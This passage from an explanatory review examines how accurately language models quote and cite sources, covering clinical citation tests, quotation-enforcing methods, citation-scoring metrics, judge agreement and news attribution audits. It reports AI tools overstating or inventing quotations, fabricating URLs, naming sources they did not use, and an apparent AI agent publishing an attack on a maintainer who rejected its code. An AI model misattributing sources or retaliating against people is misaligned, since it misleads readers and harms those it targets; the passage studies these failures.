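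Eleven of the fourteen models gave a verbatim quotation for more than 90% of their claims. The other three are small models, and they fell short partly because of how they formatted citations. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation can count for up to five claims before it, the share of its claims with a citation rises from 50% to 86%. But however citations are counted, about a third of its quotations did not match the source.

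Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 both provide a verbatim quotation for about 98% of their claims, but the quotations fully support 75.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and only 37.1% of Opus 5's.

Of the 401 Opus 5 claims that had a verbatim quotation but not full support, 347 added a detail that the quotation lacks. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gives the dose and the purpose but not when to start. The other 54 claims overstated something in the quotation, for example by turning "may consider" into "should" or by widening the group of patients. That is about 8% of the claims with a verbatim quotation, compared with just under 5% for GPT-5.4. Overstatements are less common than added details but more serious, because the quotation itself shows that the claim goes too far.

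Sentence length explains some of the difference between the two models. About half of Opus 5's quoted claims run to 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's, and a longer sentence needs more evidence. However, Opus 5 also did worse on claims of under 25 words, where its quotations fully supported 59% of claims, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 quoted slightly more text per claim, roughly 285 characters compared with GPT-5.4's 260, based on the published averages.

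The gap between the models is more certain than the exact percentages. Two of the paper's authors labeled 70 claims by hand and agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of them. The judge was stricter in every disagreement, so the published rates may be a little low. In two repeat runs, Opus 5 scored about 43% both times, and GPT-5.4 scored 81% and 79%. A different judge, Grok 4.3, gave both models lower scores, but GPT-5.4 was still far ahead.

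### Searching for better quotations

A claim that goes beyond its quotation may still come from the guideline. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues took the claims that were only partly supported because they added a detail. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each claim, the question and all the sections the answering model had read, and asked it to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim. A program then checked whether those passages were in the guideline.

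The search succeeded for 316 of the 345 such claims by Opus 5, which raised its share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rose to 92.7%, so the gap between the models shrank from 38 points to less than 8. Opus 5's low score therefore mostly reflects quotations that left out evidence available to the model, rather than false claims. The instructions to the judge likewise describe an added detail as "a coverage gap, not dishonesty".

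The 85.1% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same model found the passages and decided they were sufficient, and the hand labels covered only the earlier judgments. After the search, Opus 5 still had 98 claims without full support. Of these, 13 had no verbatim quotation, 31 contained additions that the search had not resolved, and 54 were the overstatements, which the search did not cover.

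Part of the shortfall came from the prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" passage. Zhang and colleagues reran the test with one line changed to ask for a passage supporting every point of the claim. Quotations became 27% longer on average, and the share of claims they fully supported rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, before any search for better passages. Developers should use the second wording, but even then a careful clinician would have to check nearly half of Opus 5's claims against the guideline, which the quotations were supposed to make unnecessary.

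### Ways to secure exact quotations

A leading model with the source text in its context will usually quote it accurately if prompted to. Developers can also train a model to quote, as DeepMind did with GopherCite in 2022. The other methods use software to prevent or correct misquotation, and they matter more for small models or when even one altered word would do harm.

One such method is to let the model choose a passage and have software copy it. The programmer Simon Willison explains that Matt Yeung called this "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic built the idea into a feature for developers. According to its documentation, *Citations*, software first splits the document into sentences. As the model writes its answer, it outputs pointers to sentences in a standard format instead of retyping them. The software then looks up each pointer and places the original text beside the claim. An earlier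 version of *Citations* described the result as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

This guarantees that the copied words are in the document, and copying whole sentences prevents a quotation from losing a "not" from the middle. But the model can still cite a sentence that does not support its claim. It can also leave a claim without a citation, and Anthropic tells developers to check for this. Prompts that demand only structured data, such as a JSON object, may produce few citations or none. The model still writes the rest of the answer word by word, so the guarantee does not cover anything it puts in quotation marks there.

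The published evidence on how well the feature works comes from interested parties. Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives in its own tests. In the same announcement, the chief executive of Endex, a customer in finance, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. A drop to zero is plausible for invented passages, since copying rules them out. But Opus 5's quotations in the clinical test were already exact, so copying alone would not have closed the gap in support.

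*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) presents FullCite, a system that uses two other methods, and compares it with plain prompting. The first method is constrained generation, in which FullCite tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's identifier or a quotation. During a quotation, it blocks every next word that would depart from the document's text, so the model cannot misquote. This requires control over how the model picks its words.

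The second method is matching after writing. The model writes freely, and software then compares each attempted quotation with passages in the cited document. It measures the overlap between two sets of words, A and B, as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. If the best passage scores at least 0.7, the software substitutes it for what the model wrote. In the blood-pressure example from earlier, the report had "lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks" and the model quoted "reduced". The two versions share eight words out of ten, which gives 0.8, so the software would restore "lowered". It would do the same if the model had written "diastolic" for "systolic". The quotation would then be correct, while the claim in front of it would still be about the wrong kind of pressure.

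Yeginbergen and colleagues tested these methods with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on general (ASQA), biomedical (BioASQ) and mixed expert (ExpertQA) questions. The first number in each cell is a score for how closely the quoted passages match a reference set of evidence. The second is a score for how similar the quotation is in meaning to the claim. Higher is better for both.

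| Model and method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompting | 12.8 / 56.6 | 6.2 / 64.9 | 5.6 / 64.6 |
| Qwen, constrained generation | 55.1 / 51.6 | 17.4 / 53.5 | 27.2 / 53.5 |
| Qwen, matching after writing | 61.9 / 52.2 | 24.2 / 56.8 | 28.4 / 56.8 |
| Gemma, prompting | 12.4 / 63.6 | 28.8 / 69.4 | 16.0 / 69.2 |
| Gemma, constrained generation | 30.0 / 72.2 | 20.8 / 76.1 | 27.3 / 68.0 |
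| Gemma, matching after writing | 41.8 / 73.5 | 20.9 / 71.9 | 30.1 / 69.0 |

Both methods found much better evidence than prompting in most cases, though Gemma got worse on the biomedical questions. The quotations also became less relevant, meaning less similar to the claims they followed, but mainly in Qwen's results. Gemma's similarity scores mostly rose, although Yeginbergen and colleagues describe the trade-off between better evidence and relevance as general.

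They also advise caution about the similarity measure, because a model that writes a claim and a quotation together tends to make the two alike, whatever the document contains. An invented quotation can therefore look highly relevant, and some of Qwen's loss may come from replacing invented text with real text. When GPT-5.4 rated how well the quotations supported the claims, matching after writing did best overall.

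Strict rules can also leave the user without an answer. If the output breaks the format, FullCite lets the model start over up to three times and then returns a message that it cannot answer from the documents. This happened about 40% of the time on ASQA, where many documents give background without stating the answer outright. That may be acceptable for a legal or medical tool, but a general assistant that refused so often would probably lose its users.

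### Quotations from 102 scientific articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, checked quotations from three commercial tools: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM. They gave each tool the same 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Each tool had to build a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A script then searched for every quotation, ignoring differences in hyphenation, line numbering and spacing.

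All 100 of Codex's quotations matched the source word for word and were on the page it gave. Claude Code's 101 quotations also matched word for word, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101 by dropping or changing words without marking the change. Of its 94 exact quotations, only 42 were on the stated page, even though Al Kalbani and colleagues accepted either the PDF's page number or the journal's.

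A tool could quote an article accurately and still misclassify it. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing. Codex made no errors in its quotations, but it classified 79% of these 84 as substantial discussions of the plume. Claude Code did so for 40%.

The tools also wrote reviews of the same literature, where quotations are harder to check because they are scattered through the prose. Codex used no quotations. Claude Code quoted extensively, and a reviewer who checked quotations from two of its ten themes found them all accurate. NotebookLM used two quotations, and both were faulty. It gave the wrong page number for one and attributed the other to an article by Fery and Faranda, although the sentence comes from a referee's comment on their manuscript. Searching the article exposes this error, but a web search would find the sentence and seem to confirm the quotation.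 Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest asking a tool for a database as well as a written review, because a script can check every row.

### Invented quotations in the news

None of these safeguards apply once someone copies text from a chatbot into an article. On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used plotting software. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an apparent AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The story quoted his blog as warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* (2026) reports that the sentence does not appear in the blog.

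One of the article's two reporters took responsibility, saying he had been ill and in a hurry and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. In a statement published in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, he said he had not checked the quotations in his notes against the blog. Ars Technica retracted the article and later dismissed him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

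The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. On April 14 it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* recounts that the newspaper corrected the article on May 1. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, explains that the remark was a summary of Poilievre's views that an AI tool had generated and "rendered as a quotation". The corrected article instead quotes an April speech in which he did not use the word.

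In both cases the invented words began as a paraphrase or summary of someone's views, so they were plausible enough for a reporter to accept. Ars Technica could have checked the quotes in seconds by searching Shambaugh's public blog. Checking a quote from a speech requires a transcript or recording.

Ordinary editing is a poor substitute for searching the source for the quoted words. Steven Rosenbaum's *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026) describes a book that went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. After publication, he learned that 26 of its quotations did not hold up.

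## How support for a claim is scored

Researchers score how well citations support an answer in five steps. They split the answer into claims, match each claim with its citations, fetch the cited text, judge whether it supports the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. Different choices at these steps can change the same answer's score by tens of points, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if the researchers made similar choices.

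### From an answer to a set of verdicts

The easiest way to split an answer is by sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) does this in ALCE, a benchmark whose measures many later studies use. Other researchers split sentences further into atomic facts, each making a single point.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example of a model's summary of an interview about airlines. The model wrote that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts: the airlines' view of weather, their view of labor, and the experts' disagreement about each. The expert in the interview accepted the excuse about weather and rejected only the one about labor, so the claim that experts disagree about weather has no support. The summary scores zero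 out of one if the sentence is scored as a whole, but three out of four if each fact is scored separately.

Splitting a claim into separate facts shows where an error is, but it is less clear whether it improves the verdict. When Tang and colleagues accepted a sentence only if every fact in it passed, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and their own best checker's fell by 1.4, with two to four times as many checks. However, an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a system often accepted multi-part claims it had left whole when the evidence covered only part of them. Splitting too finely is also a problem, because the pieces lose their context. As a compromise, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes checking each fact a second time with the whole claim in view.

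Language models split text into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense on their own. Omitted claims are easier to miss. *GANDR* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing legal answers, notes that its annotators labeled only the claims the tool had listed, so they could not catch omissions.

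Scorers must also decide which sentences a citation covers. In ALCE, a citation counts only for the sentence it is attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, because models often cite once for several related claims. Counting earlier sentences as cited can greatly raise the share of claims with a citation, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini in the clinical test described earlier. But it can also lower a score, because the source then has to support sentences that the model may not have been citing it for.

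The judge also needs the source text. Gao and colleagues avoid the difficulties of the live web by having models cite 100-word passages from a fixed collection. Onweller and colleagues download the cited pages, but give the judge that decides whether a page is on topic only 5,000 characters of it, roughly 800 words.

Studies also differ in how they treat citations when the source's text is unavailable. Seo, Jeong and colleagues left out the pages they could not download. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* describes ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for computer science questions that can award half credit when only a source's title is available. *InsightRAG* (2026), which evaluates machine-written surveys of research, counts such a citation as unsupported. A system that cites many paywalled articles could score well if those citations are left out but badly if they count as unsupported.

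The number of grades also affects the score. The judge in *InsightRAG* grades support as full, partial or none, and its instructions place claims that overstate the paper under partial support. The reported rate of supported claims includes both full and partial support, so overstatements raise it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal reports, labels minor omissions separately but gives them the same points as a fully consistent citation. Seo, Jeong and colleagues use five grades, but most citations in their data fell at one end of the scale or the other. The few in between may still be important, because a distorted claim is harder for a reader to notice than one with no basis.

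### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that contribute to supporting their claims. In ALCE, an answer has *n* sentences, and *Cᵢ* is the set of passages cited for sentence *sᵢ*. The judge φ(*P*, *s*) returns 1 if text *P* supports sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. A sentence's recall is

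rᵢ = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(all of Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1; otherwise rᵢ = 0,

and the answer's citation recall is the average:

recall = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n.

For precision, Gao and colleagues first define an irrelevant citation. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1.

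A citation then counts as precise if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant:

precision = number of precise citations / number of all citations.

If two passages each support the whole sentence, both count under the definition, since people often cite more than one source for an important claim.

Here is an invented answer about a bridge, with four passages labeled A to D:

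| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | A gives this date. | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| "It is 420 meters long and carries two railway tracks." | B gives the length and the tracks. C gives only the length. | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| "It opened 27 years before the road tunnel beside it." | A dates the bridge to 1931. D dates the tunnel to 1958. | 1 | 2 of 2 |
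| "Engineers expect to replace it soon." | None | 0 | None to count |

Recall is 3/4 and precision is 4/5. Passage C is irrelevant by the definition because it can't support the second sentence alone and B supports it without C. Neither passage cited for the third sentence is enough alone, but removing either would leave the claim unsupported, so both count as relevant.

Other reasonable rules would score the same answer very differently. The people who checked ALCE's verdicts gave credit for partial support, so they would accept C and put precision at 5/5. Tang and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if a single document supports it, so the third sentence would fail and recall would drop to 2/4. Onweller and colleagues judge each claim-citation pair separately and fail it if the page lacks any of the facts. Of the five pairs, only A with the first sentence and B with the second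 would pass. The same answer can therefore have a precision of 80% or a "factual accuracy" of 40%, even when every judge reads the passages correctly.

The differences are also large in real data. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores for the same answers under ALCE's rules and under a revised metric. GPT-3.5-turbo's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under the revised metric, while its recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

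An answer can score well on both measures and still be poor. Gao and colleagues tested a system that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, compared with about 73% for ChatGPT, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, while ChatGPT's contained 40.4%. Gao and colleagues therefore report correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores.

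### Entailment models and small checkers

In most studies, φ is a program. The oldest kind is an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues used one called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six collections of labeled text pairs. It agreed with human raters on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Agreement on precision was lower mostly because of cases like passage C. The model has no grade for partial support, and the raters found that about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were useful.

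These errors partly cancel out in averages. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% when scored with TRUE and 74.7% when scored by people. The two scores agree less when a system uses TRUE to select its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest TRUE score. The TRUE score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. This problem is more serious for developers who train models on such scores.

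Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck, a family of small checkers. Real errors are expensive to label, so they had GPT-4 help create training examples in two ways:

- **Starting from a claim.** GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence usually produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim.
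- **Starting from a document.** GPT-4 summarizes each third of a real document in one sentence. The program removes the document's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 determines which facts in the summary still have support.

So the same claim appears with some documents that support it and others that narrowly fail to, which trains the model to check every part of the claim. The best of the original models has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 older entailment examples.

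Tang and colleagues tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten collections of claims with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects:

BAcc = ½ · [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)].

TP and TN count the claims correctly accepted and correctly rejected, while FP and FN count those wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected. Random guessing and accepting every claim both score 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but the test cost $0.24 to run with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Older specialized checkers scored between 61% and 70%.

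*HalluGuard* (2025) lists results for a later, seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a system that matches the best published checkers as of November 2026. The benchmark has since gained an eleventh collection, but the averages below cover only the original ten, which include ExpertQA and REVEAL.

| Checker | Average of the ten | REVEAL | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
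| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters (2024) | 74.7% | 86.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 75.3% | 87.8% | 59.2% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 76.8% | 88.0% | 59.2% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 78.7% | 90.6% | 60.0% |

Checkers have improved by less than four points since GPT-4's result in 2024, while language models have advanced greatly on other tasks. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, checkers have hardly improved and are still not far above guessing. This is probably partly because some of the labels are wrong.

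### Language models as judges

*AttributionBench* (2024) found that judging whether a source supports a claim is very hard even for GPT-4 and a specially trained GPT-3.5. Onweller and colleagues cite a macro-F1 score of 80% for the trained GPT-3.5. Macro-F1 gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer judges on a long report with 624 pairs of claims and citations. They had planted errors in about 60% of the claims. One edited claim says that a Taylor series, which is used to approximate functions, is a finite sum, but the textbook it cites defines the series as an infinite sum. A judge should rate this source as relevant but reject the claim. Six language models proposed the correct labels, and a person reviewed every label.

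Leung and colleagues report F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) for the verdicts on support. F1 is high only if a judge accepts most of the good citations and few bad ones. The eight judges scored from 0.65 to 0.75, and their margins of error all overlap, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. This one report therefore gives developers little reason to pay for the most expensive judge.

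Two judges with similar F1 scores can still give very different results. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67, but the first wrongly rejected 47% of the supported citations and the second only 18%. The published rates imply that GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 73 citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 165, when the correct number was about 115. The same report would score 12% with GPT-OSS-120B and 26% with GPT-5.4-mini. Readers therefore need to know whether a study's judge is strict or lenient, as well as which judge was used.

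### How often judges and people agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when most labels are the same, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected from chance alone. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with researchers on ScholarQA-CS2. At first the researchers chose which claims to assess, but the judge often chose different ones, which made the comparison unreliable. When both assessed the same claims, they agreed on 69% of judgments about whether a claim was fully supported and 75% of judgments about single citations. The judge was usually more lenient than the researchers.

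| Study | Judge and task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Entailment model, full support | 85% (κ = 0.70) |
| Gao and colleagues | Entailment model, single citations | 78% (κ = 0.53) |
| Hwang and colleagues | LLM judge, full support | 69% |
| Hwang and colleagues | LLM judge, single citations | 75% |
| Leung and colleagues | Eight LLM judges, two grades | κ = 0.58 to 0.70 |
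| Seo, Jeong and colleagues | LLM judge, five tasks including fidelity | κ = 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | LLM judge, legal citations | κ = 0.82 |
| *GANDR* | LLM audit of legal claims, four grades | 46% (κ = 0.28) |

The last two rows both concern law, so the subject cannot explain the gap between them. The labels probably explain more of it. The *GANDR* annotators often agreed with the tool that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. The tool's label for a wrong citation was the least reliable, matching the annotators' label in only 15 of 35 cases. A tool like this may be good enough to flag claims for a lawyer to read, but its explanation of the fault needs checking.

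Agreement with human assessors is a good measure of an automated grader only to the extent that the assessors' labels are accurate. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares the support grades that human assessors and GPT-4o gave to answers from 45 entries in a public evaluation. They disagreed mainly about partial support. When a second person and a Llama model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Some assessors had not read the passages carefully, and occasionally one marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained nothing relevant.

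### Ambiguous labels and model rankings

Errors in the labels can change which checker looks best. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including those in LLM-AggreFact. They excluded claims that no one could check out of context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." Four language models then judged each claim. Human reviewers examined a claim if at least one model disagreed with the official label and three LLM judges found that model's reasoning sound.

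The reviewers examined 344 claims on which the model and the official label disagreed. They judged that the model was wrong on only 68, the label was wrong on 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous. Two reviewers at first agreed on only 52.4% of the 344, but these were the hardest cases, so that rate is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary claims.

On the original labels, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck ranked second of nine checkers. After labels were corrected and ambiguous claims removed, it ranked fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models it had previously beaten. The original gaps were small, with MiniCheck at 73.4 and o1 at 72.7 in macro-F1, so it did not take many bad labels to reverse the order. After the changes, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and o1 scored 85.4.

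The corrected ranking also has a weakness, because only claims on which a general language model disagreed with the label went to review. This could reveal labels that unfairly counted against such models, but not labels that unfairly counted against MiniCheck alone. Seo, Han and colleagues excluded the four screening models from the ranking, but the remaining models may well make similar judgments. They also warn against applying their combined error rate of 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data.

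The finding that many labels are unreliable does not depend on the ranking. In the sample from ExpertQA, 14 of 100 claims were ambiguous, and the number labeled as supported rose from 50 to 57 after correction. These problems are too few to explain why checkers score only 60% there, but they limit how much those scores can improve. A difference of one or two points between checkers on these benchmarks is weak evidence that one is better.

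### Inferences that the source leaves to the reader

A source can support a claim without stating it, as in the example of George Harrison's age. Judges have to decide how much inference to allow, and their instructions differ. Leung and colleagues told their judge to check whether the specific facts are "present in the URL content", while the judge in *InsightRAG* had to check whether the paper supports every material assertion. A literal-minded judge could reject the bridge's 27 years under the first instruction and accept them under the second.

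Claims that depend on background knowledge are harder to score than claims that depend on arithmetic, which everyone can repeat. In one example that Seo, Han and colleagues discuss, a claim mentions the "Red Devils" but the source, a news article, mentions only "United". A football fan knows that both mean Manchester United and will accept the claim, but another reader may not. About a fifth of the ambiguous claims depended on unstated knowledge of this kind. The largest group involved sources that give incomplete or indirect information, and others involved rounding, such as whether "1000" matches a source that gives 1000.3.

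Worked examples help judges with such cases more than longer instructions probably would. Seo, Han and colleagues put nine worked examples in the prompt, and all but one of the language models improved. The best, o1, reached a macro-F1 of 88.7 on the corrected set. Small checkers are weaker when a claim takes several steps of reasoning to check. On one collection of complex claims, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Extra training on synthetic multi-step examples raised a similar small model from 58.5 to 66.0.

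This makes it possible to judge sound inferences but doesn't settle what should count as one. If support means that a reader with only the source would accept the claim, the "Red Devils" example fails for most readers. A newspaper for football fans could reasonably apply a looser standard, as long as it used the same one for every system it compared.

### Judges that grade their own family

A model may score answers from similar models too highly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time when it judged answers from Microsoft's New Bing. They warn that this result may be skewed because New Bing also ran on GPT-4.

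Some evidence suggests that the problem is limited. Hwang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Gemini, Claude and GPT judges. The judges' overall scores correlated strongly, at 0.73 to 0.92, and the judges agreed with the researchers' preferences about equally often. In the clinical test, the two main models ranked in the same order when a judge from another company scored them. The reviews in the TREC study are also slight evidence against family bias, since a Llama model and an independent person both tended to side with GPT-4o.

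A judge could still slightly favor models from its own family without changing the overall rankings. A direct test would have judges from several families grade human-labeled answers from those same families, then compare how often each judge wrongly accepts answers from its own family and from the others. Until such tests are routine, a model's narrow lead is suspect when the judge comes from the same family.

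### What an average hides

As with references in a paper, a low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer. If each claim in a 20-claim answer has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Errors probably cluster in practice, which would lower this figure, but readers still encounter answers with unsupported claims far more often than a 95% average suggests. Researchers can make this clear by also reporting the share of answers with at least one failure, as Seo, Jeong and colleagues do.

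That figure still gives a slightly wrong date the same weight as a reversed medical recommendation. Grading errors by severity helps only if the judge notices the severe ones. Encouragingly, Leung and colleagues' judges rejected nearly all claims that reversed the source's meaning and about 86% of claims with the subtlest planted errors, such as crediting a finding to the wrong person or understating a number.

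As with the tools that check references, however, false alarms matter more in ordinary answers, where serious errors are presumably much rarer. Suppose 1,000 claims are properly supported and five say the opposite of their source. GPT-5.4-mini, which wrongly rejected the smallest share of supported citations, would flag about 180 of the supported claims along with the five reversals. A person would have to check all of these roughly 185 claims to find the five, but that is still much less work than checking all 1,005.

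## How accurately AI assistants attribute the news

News is convenient for testing attribution because the tester can start from a known article and check whether an assistant names the right outlet and reports what the article says. Journalism researchers, public broadcasters and computer scientists have run large audits of this kind since late 2024. Their main failure rates range from 12% to more than 60%, mostly because they set different tasks and graded them differently.

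### Tracing an excerpt to its article

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University set the simplest task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Few people use chatbots this way. The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so the task was clearly within reach of existing technology.

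The graders checked whether the article, the publisher and the web address were right. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94% wrong. Grok 3 often identified the right article but invented an address for it. Of its 200 answers, 154 cited an address that led to an error page. A reader could still find a correctly identified article by searching for the headline. DeepSeek's errors made the article harder to find, because it credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

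The tools seldom expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined a query. Copilot was the exception and declined more queries than it answered. The paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more queries right than their free equivalents but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Kalai and colleagues describe the same tendency to guess when models recall facts from memory, although these tools could search the web.

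Many publishers have licensing deals that give AI companies direct access to their articles, but these deals do not guarantee accurate attribution. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner has a deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. *Time*, which has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. Ten excerpts per publisher, each tried once per tool, are too few to show whether deals improve attribution on average.

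Even when an assistant identified an article correctly, it did not always link to the publisher's copy. Perplexity Pro linked to republished copies of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, despite its partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks the crawler that collects web pages for ChatGPT. A reader can check the excerpt just as well against a faithful copy, so these cases mainly harm the publisher.

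### Answers graded by journalists

The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them and at least some issue in nine out of ten (Tobitt, 2025). Thirteen percent of the quotations credited to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article (Advanced Television, 2025).

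The BBC ran a second round with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the two published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the same four assistants. They used the free versions with default settings because most people probably use those.

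The questions came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organizers picked the questions that the most broadcasters had published something about, without considering difficulty. Each prompt began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks during the test.

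271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with significant issues |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% |
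| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and direct quotes match the source | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether it is clear which is which, and whose opinion it is | 6% |
| Editorialization | Whether the answer adds value judgments that seem to come from the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used its content |

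At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

Gemini raises the sourcing figure considerably, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Based on the published counts, the combined rate for the other three was 18%. Much of the problem was missing links, as 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant issue. Gemini also made many claims about its sources that were false or impossible to verify. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it listed key factors "according to CBC News" and cited five sources, none of them from CBC. BBC/EBU suggest that being asked to use a particular broadcaster may have led Gemini to name it without finding an article. If so, people who ask without naming a source would see this less often.

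Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant issues with those quotes. That is much worse than the near-perfect quotation by leading models that were given the document. The assistants in this test were older, free products that had to find the article first.

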